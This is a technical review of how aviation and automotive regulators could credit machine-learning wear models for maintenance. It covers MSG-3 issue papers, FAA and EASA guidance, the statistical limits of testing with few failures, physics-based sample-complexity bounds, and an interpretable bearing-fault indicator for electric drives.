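Approval has gone better for a method that measures exposure and does not have to detect damage. Parts with a fixed life in flight hours can stay on a helicopter longer if the records show that pilots have flown it gently. The trade magazine AVM reports that the FAA approved this method for Sikorsky's S-92, which lets the company extend the lives of selected parts. Accumulated thermal stress is a similar measure of exposure for an inverter module.

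### Airliners and the limit to non-safety tasks

For airliners, the manufacturer, airlines and authorities derive scheduled maintenance tasks using the MSG-3 method, which the trade association Airlines for America publishes. The International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB), whose members include the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approves changes to MSG-3 through numbered issue papers.

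MSG-3 used to have two levels. At Level 1, analysts decide how serious each functional failure would be. At Level 2, they look for a task that prevents the failure or finds it in time, such as lubrication or an inspection, and recommend a redesign if no task can keep the aircraft safe. Issue Paper 180 of 2018 added Level 3, where they ask whether monitoring can replace the task chosen at Level 2, called the "classic" task. An *alternative* replaces the classic task completely, while a *hybrid* keeps part of it, such as the 500-hour check of the chip detectors.

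The result of Level 1 determines whether Level 3 is available at all. MSG-3 sorts failures into five categories:

| Category | Effect of the failure | Can monitoring replace the task? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Evident to the crew, affects safety | No |
| 6 | Evident to the crew, affects operations | Yes |
| 7 | Evident to the crew, costs money only | Yes |
| 8 | Hidden from the crew, affects safety | No |
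| 9 | Hidden from the crew, does not affect safety | Yes |

Issue Paper 180 says the use of monitoring is "limited to non-safety tasks", and those tasks must not cover candidate certification maintenance requirements, which are checks that the manufacturer may need for its safety case. IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021), also known as Issue Paper 197, repeats this limit. It applies equally to vibration thresholds and neural networks. The limit explains why helicopter manufacturers showed little interest in Issue Paper 180. At the 2023 meeting, their representative said that most of the parts they monitor fall into categories 5 and 8.

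In the oil example, the credit depends on how analysts classify a bearing failure. If they decide it affects safety, Issue Paper 180 rules out the credit, however well the sensor performs.

Issue Paper 197 clarified which parts of a health monitoring system need certification. The original text required certification of the "associated system features", which some readers took to include the computers and algorithms on the ground, so the board added the words "on-aircraft". Staff who certify aircraft types therefore approve the sensors and equipment on board, but not a model that runs in an airline's data centre.

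It is less clear who checks that model. Airbus proposed that the airline's national authority validate the ground methods for effectiveness and reliability. Boeing proposed that the airline develop policies for the ground part and get its local regulator's approval. The board found both proposals sound but too detailed to adopt, and let manufacturers draw on them in their own handbooks. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) describes validation by the operator's authority as the way credit works under MSG-3, which is closer to Airbus's proposal than to the adopted text. An authority can judge both effectiveness and reliability from results.

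The board returned to effectiveness with Issue Paper 211, which EASA's *IMRBPB Issue Papers* lists under the title "Level 3 Analysis – AHM Effectiveness Determination" (AHM stands for aircraft health monitoring). It appears to have come from a problem Boeing described at the 2023 meeting. A part can fail for several reasons, and a monitoring system may cover only some of them. The decision logic could lead analysts to choose a hybrid that monitored an unlikely cause while the most critical cause still needed the classic inspection. Boeing wanted to move the effectiveness check to the end, when analysts know whether they have an alternative or a hybrid.

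The difficulty with a black-box model here is establishing which failure causes it can detect. An engineer can say which causes an oil debris sensor will miss, such as a crack that sheds no metal. The developer of a network trained on past failures has to check each cause separately, and some causes may not occur in the data.

Progress on airliners has also been slow. In their 2025 review, *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, Meissner, Pohya and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center, Airbus and Delta Air Lines found that operators use such systems only for non-critical tasks or to avoid unplanned breakdowns. They write that guidelines for developing certifiable systems exist for rotorcraft but not for large aeroplanes. Operators also need to be able to opt out, so a classic maintenance task has to remain available as a fallback.

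### What the FAA asks of an airline

The FAA's circular AC 43-218, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), covers the airline's side of approval. It is guidance, and an airline may comply with the law in other ways. An airline uses monitoring "for credit" when the system adds to, replaces or intervenes in accepted maintenance practice. An airline that wants to do this notifies its FAA office at least 90 days in advance. It needs a system that the FAA has "certified for credit", meaning that the design approval covers this use.

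In this circular, the FAA allows credit even for safety tasks, but sets stricter requirements for more critical systems. Criticality affects how often the aircraft must sample data, how much data may go missing and how well the airline must secure it. If the monitoring fulfils a legal requirement, such as an airworthiness directive, the system automatically counts as critical. The only flat exclusion is that monitoring can't replace the second person who must inspect Required Inspection Items, jobs on which a mistake could endanger the aircraft.

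The circular uses the word "interpretable" for measurements. Manufacturers should give operators the means to receive all data measured on board "in an interpretable format, and in engineering units". An airline should be able to see an oil temperature in degrees without decoding a proprietary data stream, but it may then feed that temperature into any model.

Several other provisions make up for the limits of whatever model the airline uses:

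- If data are missing, a technician may have to do the classic task after all.
- Whoever declares an aircraft airworthy on the basis of monitoring data needs a mechanic's or repairman's certificate.
- Accident investigators must be able to inspect the data behind such a decision.
- Operators need a way to record two kinds of error, faults that the system should have detected and missed, and alerts that the workshop could not confirm.

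The last provision produces the evidence that is hardest to get before approval. After a few years in service, the FAA can estimate the rate of missed faults on real aircraft for any kind of model. But it learns of a missed fault only if someone finds the damage another way, so the estimate becomes less reliable as airlines cut back inspections.

### The SAE checklists

The engineering body SAE International has tried to turn these demands into a procedure. In April 2024 it published ARP5987A, *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, which covers engines. In May 2025 it published ARP7122, *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, which extends the approach to the whole vehicle, including ground equipment.

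The term changed from "maintenance credit" to "airworthiness credit" because a new engine designed with the oil sensor has never had a 100-hour inspection, so nobody can count the hours saved. MSG-3 allows monitoring only as a replacement for a classic task. Rajamani gives this as one of the motives for ARP7122, which lets developers introduce monitoring without a classic backup if they analyse the safety of the whole chain and add suitable mitigation.

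ARP7122 consists mainly of nine questions. The first covers the justification for monitoring. The next six cover the design and its mitigation, including the criteria for success and the level of development rigour, and the last two cover documentation, upkeep and continued validation. Rajamani mentions five worked implementations in the document. Two are systems by Delta's maintenance division for monitoring Boeing 737 structures, one on the rear pressure bulkhead and one around Wi-Fi antennas.

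SAE's engine document leaves the most important question, "how much mitigation and evidence are enough?", to the applicant and the authority. It also prescribes no assurance levels for hardware or software. A developer of a black-box model can therefore complete the checklist and still not know whether 60 detected failures are enough or the authority will want 600.

The checklists also have limited legal standing. At the 2023 meeting, an EASA official pointed out that EU law refers to recognised standards, while an ARP is formally only a recommended practice.

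### Drafts for learned models

So far the rules hardly mention machine learning. Rajamani mentions AI once, saying that its approval for safety-critical uses will raise interesting issues of testing and verification. Separate documents are meant to cover machine learning, and Henry and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the authorities and standards bodies were still working on them.

EASA has gone furthest. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) lists four parts in the agency's first guidance on machine learning, from 2021: trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and safety risk mitigation. Learning assurance means evidence about the data, the training and the resulting model. For safety risk mitigation, EASA expects applicants to reduce by other means any risk that remains after the first three.

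Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works with a person as part of a team (Level 2). A ground-based model that estimates a bearing's remaining life and leaves the decision to an engineer would belong to Level 1. EASA's objectives become more demanding as the AI takes on more of the task and as the consequences of an error get worse, so a wear model for non-safety tasks should face relatively light demands.

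EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at the right time, about how an application produces its results. It distinguishes developers, authorities and accident investigators, who need explanations during development and after an event, from end users such as mechanics, who need them during operation.

Different people need different information from a wear model. A mechanic at the gate wants to know which bearing to look at and how certain the estimate is. An investigator wants to reproduce an earlier estimate, which requires the stored inputs and the exact version of the model. An engineer developing the model wants to know which inputs cause its errors. An interpretable model makes all of this easier, but EASA's definition of explainability concerns the information a person receives, which a black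 box with a good post-hoc explanation could in principle supply. Whether such explanations are reliable enough is an empirical question.

In 2025 EASA turned the approach into a regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*. Proposed amendments are open to comment and are not binding. In 2026 EASA proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. Aircraft are in Section B of Annex I to the EU AI Act, so a transparency duty for aviation would come from EASA's own rules.

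The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods and contains no requirements for applicants. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. This distinction is useful for prognostics because an airline can test a fixed wear model once and trust that it will run the same software next year, but would have to recheck repeatedly a model that retrains itself on each removed bearing. A joint committee of SAE (G-34) and its European counterpart EUROCAE (WG-114) has been writing a process standard for developing machine-learning components.

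Henry and colleagues name three expectations for a wear model under these documents, only one of which concerns explanation. The developer should define the conditions in which the model works and detect inputs from outside them, map where its performance degrades, and provide explanations that maintenance staff can use. Henry and colleagues have a reason to stress these expectations, because their own model, a tree of readable rules for turbofan engines, is meant to meet all three. They do not claim that it is ready for certification.

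Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao write in *Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Prognostics Using Multimodal Knowledge for RUL Prediction* that the field needs interpretable models that align with EASA's AI roadmap. This overstates EASA's position. EASA wants explanations that suit their audience, and an interpretable model is one way of providing them. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa make a similar mistake in their claim about electric drives.

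### Whether a black-box model could earn credit

None of these texts prohibits black-box models. The strictest restriction, the limit to non-safety tasks in Issue Papers 180 and 197, depends on the consequences of the part's failure. This limit also makes a black box easier to accept for those tasks, because a wrong prediction leads to a delay or a repair bill.

Aviation guidance discourages black-box models to some extent. MG 15 requires validation of the algorithm as well as the credit, and EASA's drafts add objectives that the developer of a simple vibration threshold would not face. To make up for the missing transparency, a developer has to provide measured detection rates, a stated operating range, a classic task to fall back on and a record of errors in service. This can be expensive for an airline, because it saves less money if mechanics still have to be ready to do the fallback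 inspection.

An exchange at the 2023 meeting fits this reading. A researcher from Delft University of Technology presented an AI tool that schedules aircraft maintenance based on predictions of remaining useful life. The authorities asked whether it predicted the time to failure and how it handled combined failures, and an airline association asked how the training affected the quality of the results. The minutes record no question about whether people could understand the algorithm. However, the tool was a research project that ran on simulated data, and an applicant seeking credit would probably face harder questions.

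A more serious reason for caution is that so few systems have received credit. Developers therefore can't infer much from the lack of a ban about how an authority would treat the first neural network submitted for credit.

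## What theory says about testing, data and physical knowledge

Car and aircraft rules let developers compensate for an uninterpretable model with measured results. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how many parts failed during the test, and bearing and power module tests usually produce few failures.

### What a flawless test proves

Suppose a developer tests a model on $n$ held-out units that all go on to fail, and the model warns in time about every one. Its true miss rate $q$, the share of failures it would miss in the long run, may still be well above zero. If the units are independent, a model with miss rate $q$ gets through the test without a miss with probability $(1-q)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

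$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Failed units, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A model that warned about all 15 bearings in the XJTU-SY dataset could therefore still miss almost one bearing in five, and one that warned about 60 out of 60 power transistors could miss one in twenty. The XJTU-SY team ran five bearings at each of three loads, so even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate at any one load is 45%. One miss among 15 units raises the bound to 28%. With one miss, showing a miss rate of at most 1% takes 473 failures instead of 299.

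The oil sensor in the aviation example had to detect at least 95.3% of damaged bearings. To show this with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need the sensor to detect 63 damaged bearings in a row. Showing the 80% diagnostic coverage in the inverter example takes 14 failed modules. More recordings of the same units don't help, because two recordings of one bearing are not independent.

If a method catches 15 bearings out of 15, the bound on its miss rate is 18%, whether the method is a threshold on the vibration at 108 Hz or a neural network. An engineer may have good reasons to trust the threshold more, but this test result is not one of them.

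### The older argument about software

Software engineers had this problem in the early 1990s, when civil aircraft needed systems with fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) start from the same binomial formula. They calculate how long testers would wait for the first failure of a program that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait is 114 years.

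Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a failure-free period says about the future. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it with the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a program will run for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

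$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run a billion hours in testing without failure. The developer's track record adds little confidence. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 92% after ten successes.

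Fixing faults as they appear also gives diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The frequent faults show up early, and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failure. This is a problem for learned wear models because retraining a network on a bearing it missed can change its output for every other bearing, including those it got right.

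The billion-hour figures do not carry over to prognostics, however. A wear monitor with a fallback inspection may only need a miss rate of a few per cent, which takes tens or hundreds of failures to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that nobody needs ultra-high dependability from the software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Keeping the chip-detector check every 500 hours similarly limits reliance on the monitor.

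Butler and Finelli also found that it is feasible to test systems that rarely receive an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs more than a million years of testing, but one with a single input a day needs 1.3 years. A wear model that produces one estimate a day resembles the second case. However, each useful test needs a part that actually wears out, and faster computing doesn't increase the number of such parts.

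Simulated bearings could fill the gap, but they reproduce the failures their programmers expect. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests of software feasible, which shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each answer is right. They add that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although others often cite them for one. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

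### What a fleet can add after the sale

A fleet can supply the hours and failures that a laboratory can't. A million cars that each run 300 hours a year accumulate 300 million hours in a year. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, that is just enough to support a rate below 10 FIT with 95% confidence. For the miss rate, the number of worn-out parts matters. If 0.5% of bearings fail, as SKF's industrial figure suggests, 100,000 bearings would provide 500 failures, well above the 299 in the table.

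Littlewood and Strigini accept evidence of this kind. Their example is American telephone switches, which ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. The outage shows one danger of shared software. Every car in a fleet runs the same version, so a rare condition can make all the monitors fail at once, and the failures are then not independent.

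Fleet evidence also arrives after approval. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest that some systems could face less stringent requirements early in their operational life, as an open decision about acceptable risk. For a wear monitor, the authority could avoid much of that risk by keeping the old inspection until the fleet has produced enough failures, but this would delay the savings that are the reason for installing the monitor.

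A developer may be able to combine operating experience with evidence about how the software was built. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) starts from an assessor's confidence that a program contains no faults. If that confidence is 90%, the chance of failure-free operation is at least 90% however long the program runs, and operating experience improves the estimate for the other 10%. The approach suits code that compares a vibration level with a threshold, because such code can be free of faults. It is less suited to a model that estimates remaining life, because the model will be wrong about some bearings even if its code is correct.

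Knowledge that doesn't come from testing can still count, because the final belief in the Bayesian calculation depends on the prior as well as the data. Littlewood and Strigini allow a strong prior if it has a scientific foundation, which the geometry of a bearing could provide. If an assessor judged that knowledge to be equivalent to 45 earlier bearings without a miss, 15 new ones without a miss would give a bound of about 5% instead of 18%. However, nobody has established how many bearings the knowledge is equivalent to, and an assessor could count it only if the model used it. Valentin points out that networks have no readable intermediate variables, which makes it hard or impossible to verify that they have captured a known mechanism.

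### How a physical law reduces the data needed

Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, try to calculate how many run-to-failure records a physical law can replace. They treat each record as one sample, however many measurements it contains. For each unit, they average the squared error of the RUL estimate over the unit's whole life. These averages are independent if the units are, so standard learning theory applies.

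Their first theorem limits the gap between a model's error on the training units and its expected error on new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in mean squared error is at most

$$B^2\sqrt{\frac{2p\,\ln(2en/p) + 2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $B$ is the largest RUL the model may predict, $e$ is Euler's number, and $p$ is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many arbitrary patterns a class of models can fit. A linear model with 21 sensor inputs has $p = 22$, one for each weight and one for the constant. Larger networks can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so they need more records. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of records needed is proportional to $p$ and quadruples when the allowed gap is halved.

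The second theorem shows how physics reduces $p$. Suppose engineers know that wear follows a certain type of curve, such as the power law $D(\tau) = \tau^\beta$, where $\tau$ is the fraction of life used and $D$ is the damage. The model can then use the curve to convert the sensor readings into a state of wear, and a simple function turns that state into an RUL. The data only have to determine the simple function and the curve's one or two parameters. For a simulated turbofan benchmark with 21 sensors, Le and Nguyen give these values:

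| Model | $p$ without physics | $p$ with physics | Fewer records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22 | 23 | none |
| LSTM, 5,000 weights | 320 | 23 | 93% |
| Convolutional network, 10,000 weights | 640 | 23 | 96% |
| Transformer, 50,000 weights | 3,200 | 23 | 99% |

According to the paper, an LSTM, a network that reads a time series step by step, needs 198 engines to reach an RMSE of 20 cycles, while the physics-based model needs 14.

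In the linear row, a plain linear model needs as little data as the physics-based one, so the saving comes from having few parameters to learn. The physical law is useful because it may make such a small model accurate, whereas a straight line fitted to the raw readings often won't be. The theorem compares how much data the models need and assumes that the law is true.

### How far to trust the numbers

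Taken literally, the first theorem says almost nothing about real datasets. With 100 engines, a linear model and 95% confidence, the formula gives a gap of 1.2 times $B^2$, but no error can exceed $B^2$ in the first place. Keeping the gap below 400, the square of the target RMSE, would take more than 800,000 engines. Le and Nguyen therefore replace the theorem with a simpler scaling rule for their predictions:

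$$\text{RMSE} = 0.126\,B\sqrt{p/n}.$$

They chose the constant so that the rule requires 200 engines for an LSTM to reach an RMSE of 20 cycles. The published LSTM they cite reached 16.2 cycles with 100 engines, so the rule is deliberately cautious at this point.

The value $p = 320$ for that LSTM is also a choice. In the paper's formula, $p$ grows in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights, which is about 87,000 for 5,120 weights and two layers. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so 320 is consistent with it. Le and Nguyen justify the lower value by limits on the size of the weights and say it is on the order of the number of weights times the number of layers, but that product is 10,240.

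The choice of $p$ has a large effect on the result. With $p = 10{,}240$ and the same calibration, the physics-based model would need less than half an engine. The figure of 14 engines looks reasonable largely because $p = 320$ does. The claim that fewer unknowns need fewer records is much better supported than the 93% figure.

The table compares the scaling rule's error for a network and for a physics-based model with errors from the literature, and the results are mixed.

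| Benchmark | Training units | Rule, network | Rule, physics | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turbofan engines | 100 | 28 cycles | 8 cycles | 16 (LSTM), 13 to 14 (physics-informed) |
| Battery cells | 124 | 572 cycles | 111 cycles | about 73 cycles |
| Bearings | 6 | 14,663 s | 2,572 s | median about 3,000 s, under 1,500 s with physical features |

The rule is supposed to give an upper bound on the error. For networks it does, but the bound is between 1.7 and almost 8 times the published error. For physics-informed models of the engines, the bound of 8 cycles is too low, since their errors were 13 to 14 cycles. Le and Nguyen report agreement within a factor of two to three on average, but that average includes several other quantities, and for the main bound the factor is 5.

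The engine results also don't show that the shortage of data hurts complex networks. Of four published networks, the one with the lowest $p$, 48, had the highest error, 23.8 cycles. A transformer with $p = 640$ had the lowest error, 14.7 cycles, although it had 100 engines and needed 395 under the rule. Le and Nguyen attribute the small network's high error to its being too simple for the task, which is plausible. If so, a developer can't choose a model from $p$ alone.

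For service fleets, the most useful result concerns censored records, which end before the part fails. If damage follows a power law with exponent $\beta$ and observation stops at a fraction $c$ of life, the record keeps a share $c^{2\beta-1}$ of the information about the part's condition. With $\beta = 3$, the value Le and Nguyen use for bearings, a record that stops at half of life keeps $0.5^5$, or about 3%, so it takes 32 such records to replace one complete record. At 80% of life the share is 33%. Bearing damage grows mostly near the end of life, so an operator who replaces bearings early learns very little from each one about how they fail. Le and Nguyen acknowledge that the formula works poorly for batteries, because a cell's future capacity loss can't be predicted from its present state alone.

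### The cost of wrong physics

Theorem 7 of the same paper deals with a physical law that is false. The expected squared error then has two parts:

$$\text{error} \le \Delta + O\!\left(\frac{B^2 p}{n}\right).$$

The second part shrinks as records accumulate. The first, $\Delta$, is the distance between the true wear curve and the closest curve that the assumed law allows, and no amount of data reduces it. Le and Nguyen calculate $\Delta$ as a share of the squared mean life:

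| True wear curve | Assumed linear | Assumed exponential | Assumed power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.030 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Power law (bearings) | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Stretched exponential (batteries) | 0.112 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The bearings in the benchmark last 15,760 seconds on average. If an engineer wrongly assumes that their damage grows linearly, the RMSE can't fall below $\sqrt{0.076} \times 15{,}760$, or about 4,340 seconds, which is more than a quarter of the mean life. If the engineer wrongly assumes exponential growth, the minimum RMSE is only about 500 seconds.

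That penalty is small only if the parameter in the exponential wear law can be negative. The paper first defines the law with a positive parameter, so that damage starts fast and slows down. For the table, it also allows negative values, which let the curve bend the other way and follow a bearing closely. Under the original definition, an engineer could do no better than the straight line, and the 500 seconds would become 4,340. Both versions are called "exponential", so the name of a law is a poor guide to the risk.

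According to the paper, a wrong law can still be better than none when there are few records. By the scaling rule, the linear law for bearings is more accurate than a network with $p = 130$ until there are about 66 training bearings, and the exponential law is more accurate until there are about 5,000. But the rule overstates the network's error by a factor of about five. With only six bearings, published methods reached a median error of about 3,000 seconds, already below the linear law's minimum error of 4,340 seconds. In practice, a badly wrong law may be less accurate than a black box even with very few records.

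The evidence for Theorem 7 is indirect. For batteries, assuming linear wear should add an error of 33.5% of the mean life. Le and Nguyen compare this with the gap of 11 percentage points between the errors of two published models, 20.1% and 9.1%. The simpler model also uses fewer inputs, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the assumed wear law.

All these results assume that training units and units in service come from the same population, which Le and Nguyen call the most consequential limitation for use in the field. Laboratory bearings, for example, run under more extreme loads than car bearings. A physical law might help more here than in the calculation, because the type of curve can stay the same while its parameters change, but only if the part fails by the same mechanism on the road as in the laboratory. The paper's basic model has a single mechanism throughout life, so it doesn't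 cover a power module whose solder cracks first and whose bond wires lift later.

### Whether black boxes are needed

Even if a developer has enough records to train a black box, a simpler model might do as well. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate. When data have meaningful features and are carefully prepared, complex and simple models often perform about equally well.

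Her main practical example, which is close to prognostics, is her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, with records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

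Rudin also objects that a post-hoc explanation matching the black box everywhere could replace it entirely, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require developers to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. Neither rule appears in the automotive and aviation documents discussed above.

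Later work tried to explain why simple models so often perform about as well as complex ones. The statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this set of good models must include simple ones. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a small distance $\delta$, as a deep decision tree may have a shallow one that gives nearly the same answers. If the good complex models fill a large region, it contains many models at least $2\delta$ apart, and each has a different simple model near it that is also good.

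*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with credit data from the scoring company FICO. Seven types of model predicted loan defaults with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, and the most accurate was an additive model that people can read. A decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. The models relied on different features, though. Scrambling an external risk rating raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%.

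This last finding is a reason for caution about inferring a physical mechanism from an interpretable model. Several such models could fit data from 15 bearings equally well while relying on different vibration bands, and the test data couldn't show which would still work on the road. A simple model that fits well may also have no physical basis, so engineers who want a model to use fault frequencies have to build them in.

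The argument depends on noise, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise enlarges the share of good models and leads analysts to simpler ones. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the effect may be weaker without noise. In image recognition, for example, a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and complex networks dominate.

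Prognostics has both kinds of problem. A vibration recording may show almost conclusively whether a bearing has a pit now, so diagnosis from raw signals resembles image recognition, and a large network could have an advantage. When the bearing will fail depends partly on future loads and small differences between bearings, which no model can determine from today's signal. Rudin's argument should therefore apply better to the RUL estimate than to fault detection.

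*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that if very different algorithms score about the same on a dataset, an equally accurate simple model may well exist. The four networks' scores on the turbofan benchmark ranged from 14.7 to 23.8 cycles, which makes such a model seem less likely there, although four neural networks are a narrow sample of algorithms.

### Reliability without understanding

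Rudin's critics can accept that simple models are often as good as black-box models and still deny that people need to understand a model before they rely on it. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is too unclear to justify the importance people give it. People usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or detecting discrimination, and Krishnan argues that there are often other ways to achieve that purpose.

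In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a person can justifiably believe a medical algorithm's result without understanding how the algorithm works, if it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness tests, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. They add that a reliable result doesn't by itself determine what a doctor should do.

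The battery monitor supports the critics' position, because testers can check its readings without knowing its algorithm. For a bearing, the same approach is limited by the 18% bound. A few failures can't establish that a model is reliable, and by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a short history of use adds little evidence. So the dispute depends more on how many failures a developer can observe than on philosophy.

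Durán and Jongsma's list also includes expert knowledge, however. An engineer who trusts a bearing threshold because of the geometry of rolling balls is relying on physics tested on far more than 15 bearings, and a reliabilist can count that testing as evidence for the threshold. The same testing gives little support to a black box trained on raw vibration, unless its developer can show that the network responds to the frequencies this geometry predicts.

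## An interpretable indicator for the bearings of electric drives

Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa build bearing geometry into their indicator, the spectral fault receptive field. It has one filter for each type of bearing damage, set to the matching fault frequency, so each output refers to a part that a technician can inspect. They first set the filters by hand, then let an algorithm adjust them to predict remaining life better, which made the indicator much harder to interpret.

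### From vibration to one number per fault

The indicator's name comes from the eye, where some nerve cells in the retina respond to light at the centre of a small patch of the visual field and respond less when there is also light in the ring around it. These cells therefore react to contrast but hardly to uniform brightness. The indicator treats frequencies in the same way. It adds up the vibration in a narrow band at a fault frequency and subtracts a fraction of the vibration in a wider band around it, so a sharp peak should raise the indicator's value and general noise should not.

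The calculation uses 1.28 seconds of vibration from one accelerometer. A Fourier transform turns this into a spectrum $|A(f)|$, the strength of the vibration at each frequency $f$, in steps of 0.78 Hz. The method skips the envelope step, so it searches for the impacts caused by a pit at low frequencies, where they are often weak.

A pit causes peaks at the fault frequency and at whole multiples of it, called harmonics. A pit in the turning inner race also moves in and out of the zone that carries the load, so the strikes vary in strength. This adds smaller peaks, called sidebands, on both sides of each harmonic. At 35 turns per second, the inner-race frequency of 172 Hz has sidebands at 102, 137, 207 and 242 Hz. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa use ten harmonics for every fault, plus two sidebands on each side of every harmonic for the inner race and the balls. That makes ten frequencies each for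 the outer race and the cage, and fifty each for the inner race and the balls.

Around each frequency $f_0$ on the list, the method places a narrow and a wide bell-shaped weight, both of the form

$$G(f) = \exp\left(-\frac{(f-f_0)^2}{2s^2}\right), \qquad s = \frac{W}{2\kappa}.$$

Here $W$ is the bandwidth, and $\kappa$, the "sigma rule", is the number of standard deviations $s$ between the middle of the band and its edge. A higher $\kappa$ gives a narrower bell. Where bells from neighbouring frequencies overlap, the method uses the higher one. The output is

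$$\int \left[G_{\text{narrow}}(f) - \kappa_H\, G_{\text{wide}}(f)\right]|A(f)|\,df,$$

and the inhibition factor $\kappa_H$ determines how much of the surroundings the filter subtracts. The method does this for each fault and each accelerometer, which gives the eight indicators.

### What tuning did to the filter

Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa manually chose a narrow band of 4 Hz, a tenth of the highest shaft speed in the data, and a wide band of 12 Hz. Wider bands would have mixed up different faults, and narrower ones would have missed peaks that deviate from the calculated frequency. The algorithm kept these bandwidths and changed the two sigma rules and the inhibition factor. The table compares the hand-set values with the ones that gave the lowest prediction error. The lower rows are calculated from the published formula for one isolated frequency and do not appear in the paper.

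| | Set by hand | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma rule, narrow band | 2 | 1.0253 |
| Sigma rule, wide band | 2 | 0.8905 |
| Inhibition factor | 1/3 | 0.8647 |
| Standard deviation, narrow and wide | 1.0 and 3.0 Hz | 2.0 and 6.7 Hz |
| Weight of a peak exactly at 107.9 Hz | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Weight of the same peak if it lies 1% lower | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Most negative weight nearby | −0.20 | −0.62 |
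| Output for flat noise of height 1 | 0 | −9.7 |

As the comparison with the eye suggests, the hand-set filter subtracts a wide bell curve from a narrow one. The wide curve is three times as broad and a third as tall, so flat noise cancels exactly, and a peak at the fault frequency keeps two thirds of its height.

The tuned filter subtracts about three times as much of the surroundings as it needs to cancel flat noise. Suppose the noise has height 1 and a pit adds a peak of height 10 in a single step of the spectrum. The hand-set output then rises from 0 to 5.2, and the tuned output rises from −9.7 to −8.7. If the noise instead doubles without any peak, the hand-set output stays at 0, while the tuned output falls to −19.4. A damaged bearing usually produces both a peak, which raises the tuned output, and more noise, which lowers it.

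So the tuned outer-race indicator mostly measures general vibration near the outer-race frequencies, with the sign reversed. An engineer can still recompute it from the formula, but can no longer take a rise as evidence of a pit. A warning limit of four times the starting level makes no sense for a number that starts negative and may fall as the damage grows.

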